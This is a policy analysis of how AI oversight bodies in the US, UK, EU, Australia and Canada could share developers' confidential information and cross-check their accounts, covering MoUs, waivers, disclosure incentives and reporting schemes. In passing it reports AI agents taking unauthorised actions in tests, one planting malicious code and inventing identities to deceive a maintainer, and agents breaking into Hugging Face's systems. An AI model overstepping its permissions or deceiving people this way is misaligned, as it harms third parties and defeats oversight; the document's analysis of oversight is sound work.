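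An agreement cannot give an agency powers that it lacks under statute, so an MoU between CAISI and a foreign institute would not lift the ban on disclosing a research partner's secrets. This is why IOSCO made countries change their laws before they could sign its memorandum. State public-records laws may also require officials to release documents they received from a federal agency, even if the agency promised confidentiality.

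### Consent: how merger waivers work

Competition authorities deal with the problem by asking the company. A large merger may need approval in Washington, Brussels and London at the same time, and each authority must keep the companies' documents secret. A *waiver* is a firm's written consent for named authorities to discuss its confidential information with each other. In practice it works like this:

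1. The companies tell each authority which others are reviewing the merger, and the authorities contact each other. They can already discuss timing and their own general thinking.
2. An authority asks each company for a waiver, often before the formal filing. The FTC and the Justice Department published a joint model for this in 2013.
3. Each company signs a letter to each authority. The letter identifies the merger and the authorities that may receive information, and sets out whether it covers everything or only certain documents. Companies usually exclude privileged material, because legal advice that is privileged in Washington may not be in Brussels. In the *Akzo Nobel* case of 2010, for example, the Court of Justice refused to protect advice from in-house lawyers in competition investigations.
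4. The officials handling the case compare documents, evidence and possible remedies. Each authority protects what it receives under its own law.
5. The permission ends with the case. It never allows publication.

Companies sign confidentiality waivers because an authority that cannot talk to its counterparts may take longer, or demand a remedy that conflicts with another's. AI developers have less reason to sign, because they do not generally need an overseer's approval to release a model. Signing is also voluntary, so a developer that has told its overseers different things can decline.

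A company's waiver covers only its own information. OpenAI could consent to the AI Office and Cal OES discussing its records of the Hugging Face breach, but it could not consent on behalf of Hugging Face, whose systems and customers also appear in those records. A developer also could not release an NSA assessment of its model, because that decision belongs to the NSA.

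## What do the AI institutes' agreements allow?

The AI institutes in London and Washington get most of their information about a developer from what the developer agreed to show them. Whether they can share it with each other depends partly on what each institute promised the developer and partly on what the institutes have agreed between themselves. An institute that has contracted to keep a document confidential cannot show it to a foreign counterpart, even if both governments have committed to sharing.

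How useful an agreement would be for a cross-check depends on who the parties are, what they share, whether the shared material includes a developer's confidential information, whether the agreement binds anyone, and whether the recipient may use what it learns in enforcement. Governments have published some of these agreements in full. For others they have released only a summary or an announcement, without the confidentiality terms.

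### Agreements between institutes

The British and American governments agreed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety on 1 April 2024. According to the summary in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), their AI safety institutes intend to develop a common approach to evaluating models, test at least one publicly accessible model together and explore staff exchanges. They also intend to share information "across the breadth of their activities", in accordance with national laws, regulations and contracts.

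The scope is very wide because nothing limits it to published research, but the reference to contracts narrows it considerably, as do national laws such as the American ban on disclosing a research partner's secrets. The summary contains no rule on enforcement and describes everything as an intention. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, which the two governments signed in September 2025, continued the partnership between the institutes and covers measurement science, model capabilities and staff exchanges.

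Australia and Canada have published the full text of a similar agreement. Under the Australian Government's *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), the two responsible departments may exchange information on AI risks, methods, tools and evaluations. Each promises to keep confidential what the other supplies, subject to its own laws. The recipient does not need the sender's consent to pass material to a third body, known as *onward sharing*, but it will "seek to provide reasonable notice" and will tell the third body that the material is confidential.

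These terms are surprisingly helpful to a cross-check. If Canadian law allowed it, a Canadian official who received an Australian test result could show it to a regulator after giving notice. No clause stops the regulator from using the result in enforcement. But a cautious official would probably want tighter terms before sending a developer's secrets abroad, and the MoU lets the departments negotiate separate arrangements for particular exchanges. It doesn't authorise sharing material with a security classification, and the departments don't intend it to cover information about identifiable people, so they would have to edit out the names of on-call engineers before sending an incident log. The MoU creates no legal obligations, and either side can end it with six months' notice.

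On 25 May 2026, British and Australian ministers signed an MoU in Canberra between the UK's AISI and the Australian AI Safety Institute, which Australia was still setting up. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists emerging capabilities, risks and good testing practice among the subjects the institutes will share information about. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* also mentions sharing research findings and possible staff exchanges. Neither account mentions information that a developer has given either institute in confidence.

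Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and emerging risks, and better information sharing, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose intelligence agencies work closely together. These channels could carry material too sensitive for an ordinary e-mail between institutes, possibly including a finding about an unreleased model. However, they are difficult to use for bodies outside the intelligence world, such as a state emergency office. The two countries have agreed to explore coordinated evaluations, but not yet to test the same model together.

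### The international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is made up of government testing bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In their mission statement, the members planned to build common testing practices, work that might include joint tests and sharing the results of domestic evaluations "as appropriate" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They changed the name in December 2025 and made the UK their coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

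The network's recent publications concern how to test AI and include little about what members found in any particular model. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced a list of agreed practices and open questions in February. The members met again in Seoul in July and completed their first guidance document. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance explains how to choose benchmarks, how to draw out a model's full ability, which logs to keep and how to make two evaluations comparable.

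If institutes use common methods and keep proper logs, later cross-checks could be more reliable, because two institutes with different results for the same model could rule out differences in testing as the cause. But the network's statements don't give members a right to see each other's results, and they contain no terms for protecting developers' documents. Members also have different aims. According to NIST, CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

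The EU's membership gives its AI Office regular contact with the other members' institutes. That contact seems to be limited to methods, and the 2024 mission statement is too general to be the confidentiality arrangement that Article 78(5) of the AI Act requires. The AI Office appears to have no published agreement with CAISI or the UK's AISI for exchanging developers' confidential information.

### Agreements with developers

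CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Each agreement set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to give the companies feedback on safety "in close collaboration with its partners" at the British institute, so the companies knew from the start that British officials would be involved. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* described the agreements as not legally binding.

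On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* confirmed that Anthropic and OpenAI were working under updated MoUs. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none so that testers can see what a model can do.

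The 2026 agreements seem to make sharing easier inside the US government. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. A taskforce member whose own agency had received a different description of the same model would be well placed to notice the discrepancy. Unlike the 2024 announcement, the May announcement did not mention the British institute, though this may mean little because press releases leave out many things. The May announcement also did not cover whether the agreements bind the companies or allow agencies to use the results in enforcement.

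The UK has published its MoUs with three developers, which deal mainly with economic matters, such as AI in public services, and each include a short passage on security. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), Anthropic and AISI agree to continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) goes a little further. Cooperation with OpenAI "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information, and work to deepen knowledge across the British government of models' capabilities and risks.

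Google DeepMind made the firmest commitments. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which runs for 36 months, the company will give AISI priority technical access to its frontier models and exchange information on emerging security risks and on signs that AI progress is accelerating. It also commits to supporting the Technology Prosperity Deal, and so indirectly to cooperation between the British and American institutes. A separate research agreement provides for shared access to data and joint publications, according to UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*.

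All three British MoUs are voluntary and "without prejudice" to any binding agreements. This wording suggests that any detailed confidentiality terms are in separate contracts. Such contracts are probably among those that limit sharing under the UK–US MoU, and their terms are not public. The three MoUs neither permit nor forbid AISI to pass a company's information to a foreign institute.

Anthropic also signed an MoU with Australia in April 2026. It covers technical exchanges with safety institutions, including Australia's institute, and the parties did not intend it to have legal effect. The Australian Government (2026) added that the company would get no preferential treatment in regulatory decisions. This is the closest any published MoU with a developer comes to addressing enforcement.

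| Agreement | Parties | What they share | Developer's confidential information? | Binding? | Use in enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–US, 2024 | Two governments, for their institutes | Information across their work; joint tests | Yes, if laws and contracts permit | Worded as intentions | No published rule |
| Australia–Canada, 2026 | Two departments, for their institutes | Risks, methods, tools, evaluations | Possible; nothing with a security classification | No | No use limit |
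| UK–Australia, 2026 | Two governments, for their institutes | Capabilities, risks, research findings | Not mentioned | Worded as aims | Not mentioned |
| UK–Canada, 2026 | Two governments, for their institutes | Capabilities, risks, sensitive reports | Possible through Five Eyes channels | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| International network | Ten members, including the EU | Testing practices; some results | Not mentioned | Worded as intentions | Not mentioned |
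| CAISI and developers | CAISI and five companies | Models, including unreleased ones | Yes | Not in 2024; later terms not announced | Not announced |
| UK and developers | British government and three companies | Research, technical information, model access | Probably, under separate contracts | No | Not mentioned |
| Australia–Anthropic, 2026 | Australian government and Anthropic | Technical exchanges | Not mentioned | No | No favours in regulatory decisions |

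### Joint tests of the same model

The UK–US agreement led to the sharing of test results within three months. Alder's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, citing an Anthropic blog post, reports that the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and passed the results to its American counterpart. The American institute did not announce its own agreement with Anthropic until the end of August, so the British institute was able to give it information about an American company's model before it had a formal arrangement to get that information itself.

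The institutes then tested an upgraded version of the same model during a limited period before its release in October 2024. Their report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) is the closest public equivalent to a shared record of a developer's model. It covers biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, but they worked together on the methods and on interpreting the findings. Both first tried their tests on a small set of practice tasks and corrected faults that might have made the model look weaker than it was. They also gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release.

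The institutes mostly used different tests, so their results neither confirm nor contradict each other. In biology, the Americans used questions from LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work. Without outside tools, the model scored well below human experts in every category they tried except reading tables. With tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British did not publish their biology findings, but that decision did not stop them from showing the findings to their American colleagues.

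The report records what the institutes measured, and a cross-check could compare those results with what Anthropic told each institute. The institutes cautioned that their findings were preliminary and that a later version of the model might behave differently. They also cautioned that they had tuned their testing software for Claude, which makes comparisons with other companies' models less fair. The report gives two release dates for the same model, 22 October in the introduction and 10 October in the description of the methods, so the model's technical name, which ends in 20241022, would be a safer identifier for a cross-check.

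In 2025 the institutes worked together again, looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported that both companies had improved their security as a result. According to UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the companies supplied tools and details of their safeguards that they had not made public. Anthropic also gave government researchers systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). Because both institutes were working on the same systems, a company would have found it hard to give them different descriptions unnoticed. This is a strong practical argument for joint testing, although the institutes were looking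 for security flaws and had no particular reason to compare the companies' accounts.

### What changed during 2026

The Associated Press reported that CAISI has stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform. Its agreements still let it test models, and the UK–US MoU still lets it share results privately. But anyone can use a published assessment without an agreement, so California, the AI Office and any researcher can compare it with what a developer has told them. Overseers without a formal link to CAISI have lost that opportunity, although CAISI is probably testing more models than it did in 2024.

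The White House then decided not to publish the testing framework that Executive Order 14409 had called for. On 4 August officials went through a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only companies that might take part would know the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries in the industry that companies left out of the briefing would know too little about the framework to join.

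Secrecy also hampers foreign and state overseers. If the EU's AI Office doesn't know what the framework asks for, it cannot tell whether a developer gave the US government an assessment that the AI Office should also have received. The framework is voluntary, but the US government has other ways to press a company. In June it had placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which effectively took them off the market. It then worked with the company on the models' security before they became available again.

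British access became uncertain in September. Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and other companies. A few weeks earlier, AISI had reported that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the company's cyber safeguards. Investigators found no harm outside the test.

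Anthropic had not given a reason, and Ticong left open whether the company was avoiding a tester that had embarrassed it. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, but the same had been true of Mythos 5, which AISI did test.

Another possible explanation appeared on 25 September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Officials wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The concern is reasonable for models that are very good at finding software flaws, since each extra copy could leak. Nobody has established whether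 the request, or an earlier version of it, influenced Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1.

The request did not require either company to break an agreement. The British MoUs with Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary and do not promise access to any particular model. The UK–US MoU commits the institutes to cooperating, but does not commit the White House to letting American companies cooperate with the British. Even a short delay would have weakened joint testing. The American agencies would have tested first and might have asked for changes, in which case the British would have received a later version of the model. The two institutes would then have been unable to tell whether a difference in their results came from the tests, the changes or the developer.

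The administration withdrew the request about two weeks later. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, relayed a report in the Telegraph on 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. If the Telegraph is right, the MoUs permit what they permitted in August, but they are now harder to rely on, because one informal request was enough to suspend the access that all the joint tests depended on.

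### The Paris Call's incident alerts

The agreements described so far mainly concern model testing, so they would do little to help overseers compare accounts of an incident. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration of 9 November 2026, deals with incidents directly. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the signatories as France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. They promised to improve how they share alerts about serious incidents. The declaration sets no deadline for an alert, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

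If OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face again, each company could send an alert, because both have signed. Officials would then have both companies' accounts of the incident. In July, the two companies' accounts differed. France, Finland and the Netherlands are also EU members, and the AI Act allows their authorities to exchange confidential information with the AI Office. An alert that reached French authorities could therefore be compared with OpenAI's report to the AI Office, if the Act required OpenAI to report the incident.

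All this depends on who receives the alerts, which Macron's summary of the commitments did not specify. The biggest gap is that the United States and the UK, whose institutes do most of the testing, did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google, Meta and China did not sign either. Canada could pass an alert to the UK under their renewed partnership.

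### Which agreement would permit a cross-check today?

The UK–US MoU is the best candidate for this kind of check, because its scope is wide and the two institutes have already used it to share test results. For example, AISI made its own record of the 122 test runs of Mythos 5, so it could send CAISI the figures and, if its contract with Anthropic allowed, the transcripts. CAISI could then compare them with whatever Anthropic had told it about the model's behaviour, without having to send anything back. If the accounts conflicted, CAISI could ask Anthropic to explain, but neither institute could compel an answer.

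The institutes would find it harder to compare documents that a developer had given each of them in confidence, because officials would have to check their contracts and perhaps ask the developer for a waiver. Developers may also report control incidents to NIST. These reports might count as part of the institutes' activities and so fall under the UK–US MoU, but neither government has published an interpretation that settles this.

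CAISI's agreements with the five developers already allow experts from other federal agencies to see test results, so a federal cross-check could begin with those agreements. It would leave out state officials, who have the clearest legal right to incident reports, and the AI Office, which has no published agreement with CAISI or AISI. If either institute discovered that a developer had misled the AI Office, it would need another legal basis for telling the office, or it would have to publish the finding.

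## Does sharing make developers tell each overseer less?

Most of what the AI institutes know about unreleased models comes from voluntary disclosure by developers. If a developer expects an institute to pass a bad test result to an office that can fine or sue it, it may withhold the next one. This fall in voluntary disclosure is called a *chilling effect*. It is the most serious objection to sharing between overseers, because they can compare only the accounts that developers give them.

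### When telling stops paying

Suppose a developer discovers a fault in an unreleased model and could tell an institute that would help to fix it. The help is worth *b* to the developer. If the news reaches an enforcer, which happens with probability *q*, the developer loses *c* in fines, legal costs and bad publicity. On average it gains from telling only if

b > qc

With b = 10 and c = 50, the two sides are equal at q = 0.2. The developer tells the institute when the risk is below 0.2 and keeps quiet when it is above 0.2.

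Every new recipient raises *q*. If the institute shares its findings with several bodies, and each has an independent 5% chance of letting them reach an enforcer, *q* is about 0.19 with four recipients and 0.23 with five. The developer therefore stops disclosing when the fifth recipient is added. Real firms would respond more gradually, since they can only guess at *q*, and many would trim a report before they stopped sending it. This is not much better, because a trimmed report is harder to notice than a missing one.

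Strictly, *q* should count only the extra risk that comes from telling. Hugging Face announced the July break-in before it knew whose agents were responsible, so OpenAI could not count on its role staying secret even if it told no one. Outsiders don't see an internal near-miss, so almost all the risk comes from the developer's own report. The chilling effect should therefore be strongest for early warnings, which overseers are least able to learn about in other ways.

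California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that *c* can be large. Boone reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta uses the company's own publications against it, including a research report that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also cites the warning signs in the weeks before the breach, which OpenAI had described in August. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reported the allegation that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident. The office says its subpoenas produced mainly public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

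If this untested allegation is true, OpenAI gave an enforcer a number and held back the detail, much as the model predicts. But the case does not show that sharing between overseers led anyone to withhold information, since the reports Bonta quotes were available on OpenAI's website. Whether OpenAI and its competitors publish less from now on would be more informative.

### Does silence count as bad news?

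Two 1981 papers point the other way. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* show that a firm may reveal even unflattering facts because buyers will otherwise assume something worse. Economists call this *unravelling*.

In a simple example, ten sellers have goods with qualities from 1 to 10, and each can prove its quality or say nothing. If all of them are silent, buyers assume the average, 5.5, so sellers 6 to 10 gain by speaking. Buyers then know that a silent seller has a quality between 1 and 5 and assume 3, so sellers 4 and 5 speak too. The average of the remaining three is 2, so seller 3 speaks. That lowers the average to 1.5, so seller 2 speaks. Only the worst seller has nothing to gain from speaking, and buyers can identify it by its silence.

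The argument requires buyers to know that the seller has the information, but overseers often don't know whether a developer has it. Anthropic was unaware for about three months that one of its models had entered an outside organisation's systems, so a developer's silence may mean that nothing happened, that nobody looked or that the developer is hiding something. Sellers must also be able to prove what they say. A developer can hand over logs but will struggle to prove they are complete. Sellers must lose little by disclosing, whereas a developer that discloses faces the expected loss *qc*. Finally, buyers must be able to punish silence, which they do by paying less. CAISI cannot penalise a developer that says nothing, and an institute that depends on goodwill has reasons not to treat silence as an admission.

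These conditions come closest to holding when an overseer asks a direct question. When Anthropic left two of Representative Greg Casar's questions unanswered, he could draw his own conclusions, though he could not impose consequences for the silence. Sharing can also help meet the first condition. If an exchange of indexes showed one overseer that another held an incident report, the developer's silence about it would look suspicious. Sharing therefore gives developers more to lose by disclosing information, but also makes it harder for them to get away with silence. Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether the overseer can do anything about silence.

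### Speaking to two audiences at once

A developer whose overseers share everything is in effect speaking to all of them at once. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyses when such a speaker can be believed. In its model, the speaker knows which of two situations is true and makes a claim to two listeners, who each then choose an action. The claim is *cheap talk*, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by making it and is not bound by it, and the listeners cannot check it. They should believe it only if the speaker would have no reason to lie in either situation.

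Suppose a developer has had an incident that was either minor or serious. The invented figures below show how much the developer gains from each listener believing the truth rather than the opposite.

| What happened | Institute | Enforcer | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The incident was minor | +3 | +4 | +7 |
| The incident was serious | +2 | −6 | −4 |

A listener can trust the developer only if neither figure in its column is negative. The institute can trust the developer in private, because the developer wants help with a serious incident. The enforcer cannot, because the developer would always call the incident minor. If both hear the claim together, the developer's loss from the enforcer outweighs its gain from the institute's help, so neither can trust the claim. Farrell and Gibbons call this *subversion*, and it is a clear case of the chilling effect.

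If the institute's help with a serious incident were worth 8, the combined figure would be +2. The developer would then tell the truth to both, and the enforcer would learn something it could never have learned alone. The paper calls this *one-sided discipline*. An institute that offers a developer a lot, such as classified expertise on cyberattacks, could therefore share more without making the developer less candid.

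The paper also describes *mutual discipline*, in which a speaker would lie to each listener in private but tell the truth to both together. In one example, a firm wants bond-raters to think it is rich and a union to think it is poor. An AI developer could have similar reasons to tell investors that a model is exceptionally powerful and a regulator that it falls below a danger threshold. If both read the same statement, misstating the model's power in either direction hurts the developer with one of them.

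Farrell and Gibbons leave out reputation and any penalty for lying, so their result applies better to informal briefings than to statements to federal officials, which can be crimes if false. The speaker in their model also makes one simple claim, whereas selective disclosure usually involves telling each listener a different true part of the story.

### Reporting schemes in aviation

Aviation has encouraged people to report their own mistakes for longer than any other field. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. The FAA set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. It soon became clear that pilots would be reluctant to report their mistakes to the body that could suspend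 their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the scheme.

NASA removes names and identifying details before it shares what it learns, and FAA rules forbid using the reports in enforcement. If the FAA discovers a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the pilot filed a report within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover deliberate acts, crimes or accidents. The scheme has received more than two million reports, which suggests that these protections encourage people to report, although there is no similar system without protections to compare it with.

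The scheme would be hard to apply to AI developers. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so removing a company's name would often fail to hide its identity. Officials would also need the name to cross-check a report against a particular developer's filing.

The FAA has a closer equivalent for companies, a programme under which it normally forgoes a penalty if an airline or manufacturer reports its own violation before the agency learns of it, stops the violation at once and repairs the cause. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used this programme to report that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor then let it keep flying them for about a week. Two of the agency's inspectors raised the alarm, and in 2008 the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million. Leniency had led Southwest to report the violation,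 but the FAA office that received the report had become too friendly with the airline to act on it.

### Protected sharing of cyber-threat data

The closest American parallel is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to give the government technical warning signs of cyberattacks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Act offers protections against antitrust liability, regulatory enforcement, private lawsuits and public records requests. It also has the government quickly share the warning signs among several federal departments, including Defense and Justice. Many people propose the same combination of wide sharing and strict limits on use for AI incidents.

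The law expired on 30 September 2025. Congress has since passed short renewals with gaps between them, and the current one ends on 11 December 2026. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups had asked for a ten-year extension as part of the annual defence bill. The House version of the bill includes such an extension, but the Senate version does not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, wants Congress to first add limits on government pressure over online speech.

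The evidence conflicts on whether the lapse made companies share less. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, warned within days that it might. Inside Cybersecurity quoted Ari Schwartz, who runs an industry coalition, as saying that lawyers were "slowly being reinserted" into decisions about sharing. Before 2015, he said, their reviews had taken so long that the information was often out of date when it arrived. *Restoring America's Cyber Shield* (Tews, 2025) put the fall in sharing at 80% but gave no source. A year later, Michael Daniel, whose Cyber Threat Alliance exchanges such data, said that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

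Daniel's account is more credible than the 80% figure because he described what he had observed among his member companies, although they had already chosen to share data. The volume of data also depends on much more than legal protection. The American Security Project notes that sharing through the government's automated system fell by 96% between 2020 and 2022, when the law was fully in force, and attributes the drop to one important federal agency halting its part. The test is also less clear because companies could expect Congress to restore the protections, as it did.

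Technical warning signs are also much less embarrassing than most of what an AI overseer wants to know. The Act would probably cover a software flaw that an escaped model exploited, but probably not a manager's decision to continue the test after an alert. Daniel argued that the existing definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI, but wanted Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its model on another model's outputs.

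### What developers ask for

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes voluntary sharing, which depends on trust, from incident reporting, which the law usually requires. The Forum argues that voluntary sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or giving competitors an advantage. It therefore advises governments not to let a voluntary briefing trigger a duty to report. It recommends that legal duties cover precisely defined incidents and that near-misses normally go through voluntary channels.

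The Forum's members would clearly benefit from lighter duties, but they apply similar rules to each other. Under a March 2025 agreement, they share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, which recipients may use only for nine listed purposes related to safety and security. The Forum says this sharing has led to concrete improvements at member companies but gives no figures.

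The Forum's proposal would leave a large gap in what a cross-check could catch. OpenAI's warnings between late May and early July were precursor events of the kind the Forum would place in voluntary channels. Officials could then learn of such events only if the company chose to mention them, and could not treat their omission from an official report as a breach.

### More copies, more leaks

Sharing also creates more copies of sensitive material. If each of ten bodies has an independent 1% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is almost 10%. In December 2020, for example, the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems. Documents about the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine appeared online the next month, and the agency found that the leakers had altered some of them.

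For AI, the most damaging leak would be a model's weights. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, points out that the special methods testers need to draw out a model's dangerous abilities could also help someone misuse it. Even a test result can show competitors or criminals which line of research is worth pursuing.

This is a strong reason not to circulate complete files, but an index and a short description of each incident are enough for most comparisons. Neither would help anyone build a weapon, although regulators should not share a description of a security flaw until the developer has fixed it.

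### Would separate overseers be harder to capture?

*Capture* happens when a regulator starts to serve the firm it oversees, as the FAA supervisor did at Southwest. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) uses a mathematical model to argue that dividing power between regulators can protect against capture. In the model, a regulator may learn something unfavourable about a firm and agree to conceal it in return for a favour. A single regulator that knows everything can calculate how much the firm gains from the cover-up and bargain accordingly. If two regulators each know a part and act independently, neither knows what the other has found, and each has less discretion, which makes corrupt deals harder to arrange. By this reasoning, overseers that pool their information might again let a developer strike a deal with one overseer that knows everything.

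The objection is strongest against merging overseers, or letting one of them decide what the others may see. The White House came close to the second with its short-lived request to keep new models from British testers. The objection is weaker against comparing records, because each office keeps its own staff, powers and responsibility for its decisions. Comparing records can also reveal regulatory capture. The Bank of England had a stake in BCCI's survival and evaded the Federal Reserve's question, but the Fed learned of the auditors' findings from a prosecutor in New York.

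Officials may still adopt each other's opinions too early, as the British did with the explanation for PIP's late reports, so each overseer should record its own conclusions before reading anyone else's.

### Four ways to keep developers talking

Thurnherr's answer is to sort information by how sensitive it is. Her scheme covers what the British and American institutes should give the other members of the international network. For each kind of information, she asks whether it contains a company's secrets and whether a leak would increase the danger from AI or help a rival country. The answers produce three tiers:

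| Tier | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Testing standards and software, risk management standards, definitions of an incident | Share by default |
| "Gray Area" | Results of tests once the model is on the market, detailed testing methods, forecasts | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Results before release, access to unreleased models, detailed reports of cyberattacks on developers | Keep from the network; perhaps share with a trusted ally |

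Thurnherr warns that a developer may withhold information if an institute shares too widely, particularly when the institute cannot compel answers or does not know what to ask for. Her scheme would protect trust but provide few cross-checks, since most of the evidence that could contradict a developer is in the upper two tiers. The lowest tier would help indirectly, because overseers that define incidents the same way can compare their counts. She also expects cooperative relationships to matter less if institutes gain legal powers, in which case they could move some items down a tier.

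In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose giving different recipients different information. Governments would receive details of how a developer trains and uses its models. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would go to governments, independent experts, and competitors that contribute reports of their own. An incident report would describe the dangerous behaviour without revealing the model's design or training data. Developers could limit reports of especially dangerous capabilities to certain government bodies. Kolt and colleagues suggest making reports to competitors anonymous, but think governments with good security should know which company is involved.

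Graded disclosure reduces both *q* and the damage from a leak, but it also officially permits some selective disclosure. If a developer may lawfully tell the NSA about a capability without telling the FTC, a difference between the two agencies' files doesn't show that the developer improperly withheld anything. Overseers would need an agreed list of who is supposed to receive what before they could recognise an improper omission.

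Limits on how a report can be used reduce *c* instead. If a promise not to use a report in enforcement cut the developer's loss from 50 to 20, it would keep talking until *q* reached 0.5. If the loss fell below 10, it would talk even if every enforcer were certain to read the report. A rule that bars officials from using a document as evidence but lets them investigate the same facts, like the EU rule on competition files, lowers *c* only a little. A complete ban on enforcement use lowers it a lot, but officials may then learn of a serious violation and be unable to act. The FAA's exclusion of deliberate acts and crimes is a sensible compromise, though a company and an enforcer could disagree about whether an omission was deliberate.

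The fourth approach is to make the most important facts compulsory. Let *s* be the chance that an overseer discovers a developer's silence and *F* the penalty for it. The developer now reports if

b + sF > qc

If the report goes directly to an enforcer, *q* is 1, and with the earlier figures *sF* must exceed 40, so a one-in-four chance of discovery would require a penalty above 160. Sharing can now encourage disclosure, because it raises *s* as well as *q*. If it raises both by the same amount, the developer becomes more willing to report whenever *F* is larger than *c*. California's maximum penalty is unlikely to exceed *c* for a company of OpenAI's size, while the EU's turnover-based fines might. But sharing raises *s* only if some overseer learns the fact from another source.

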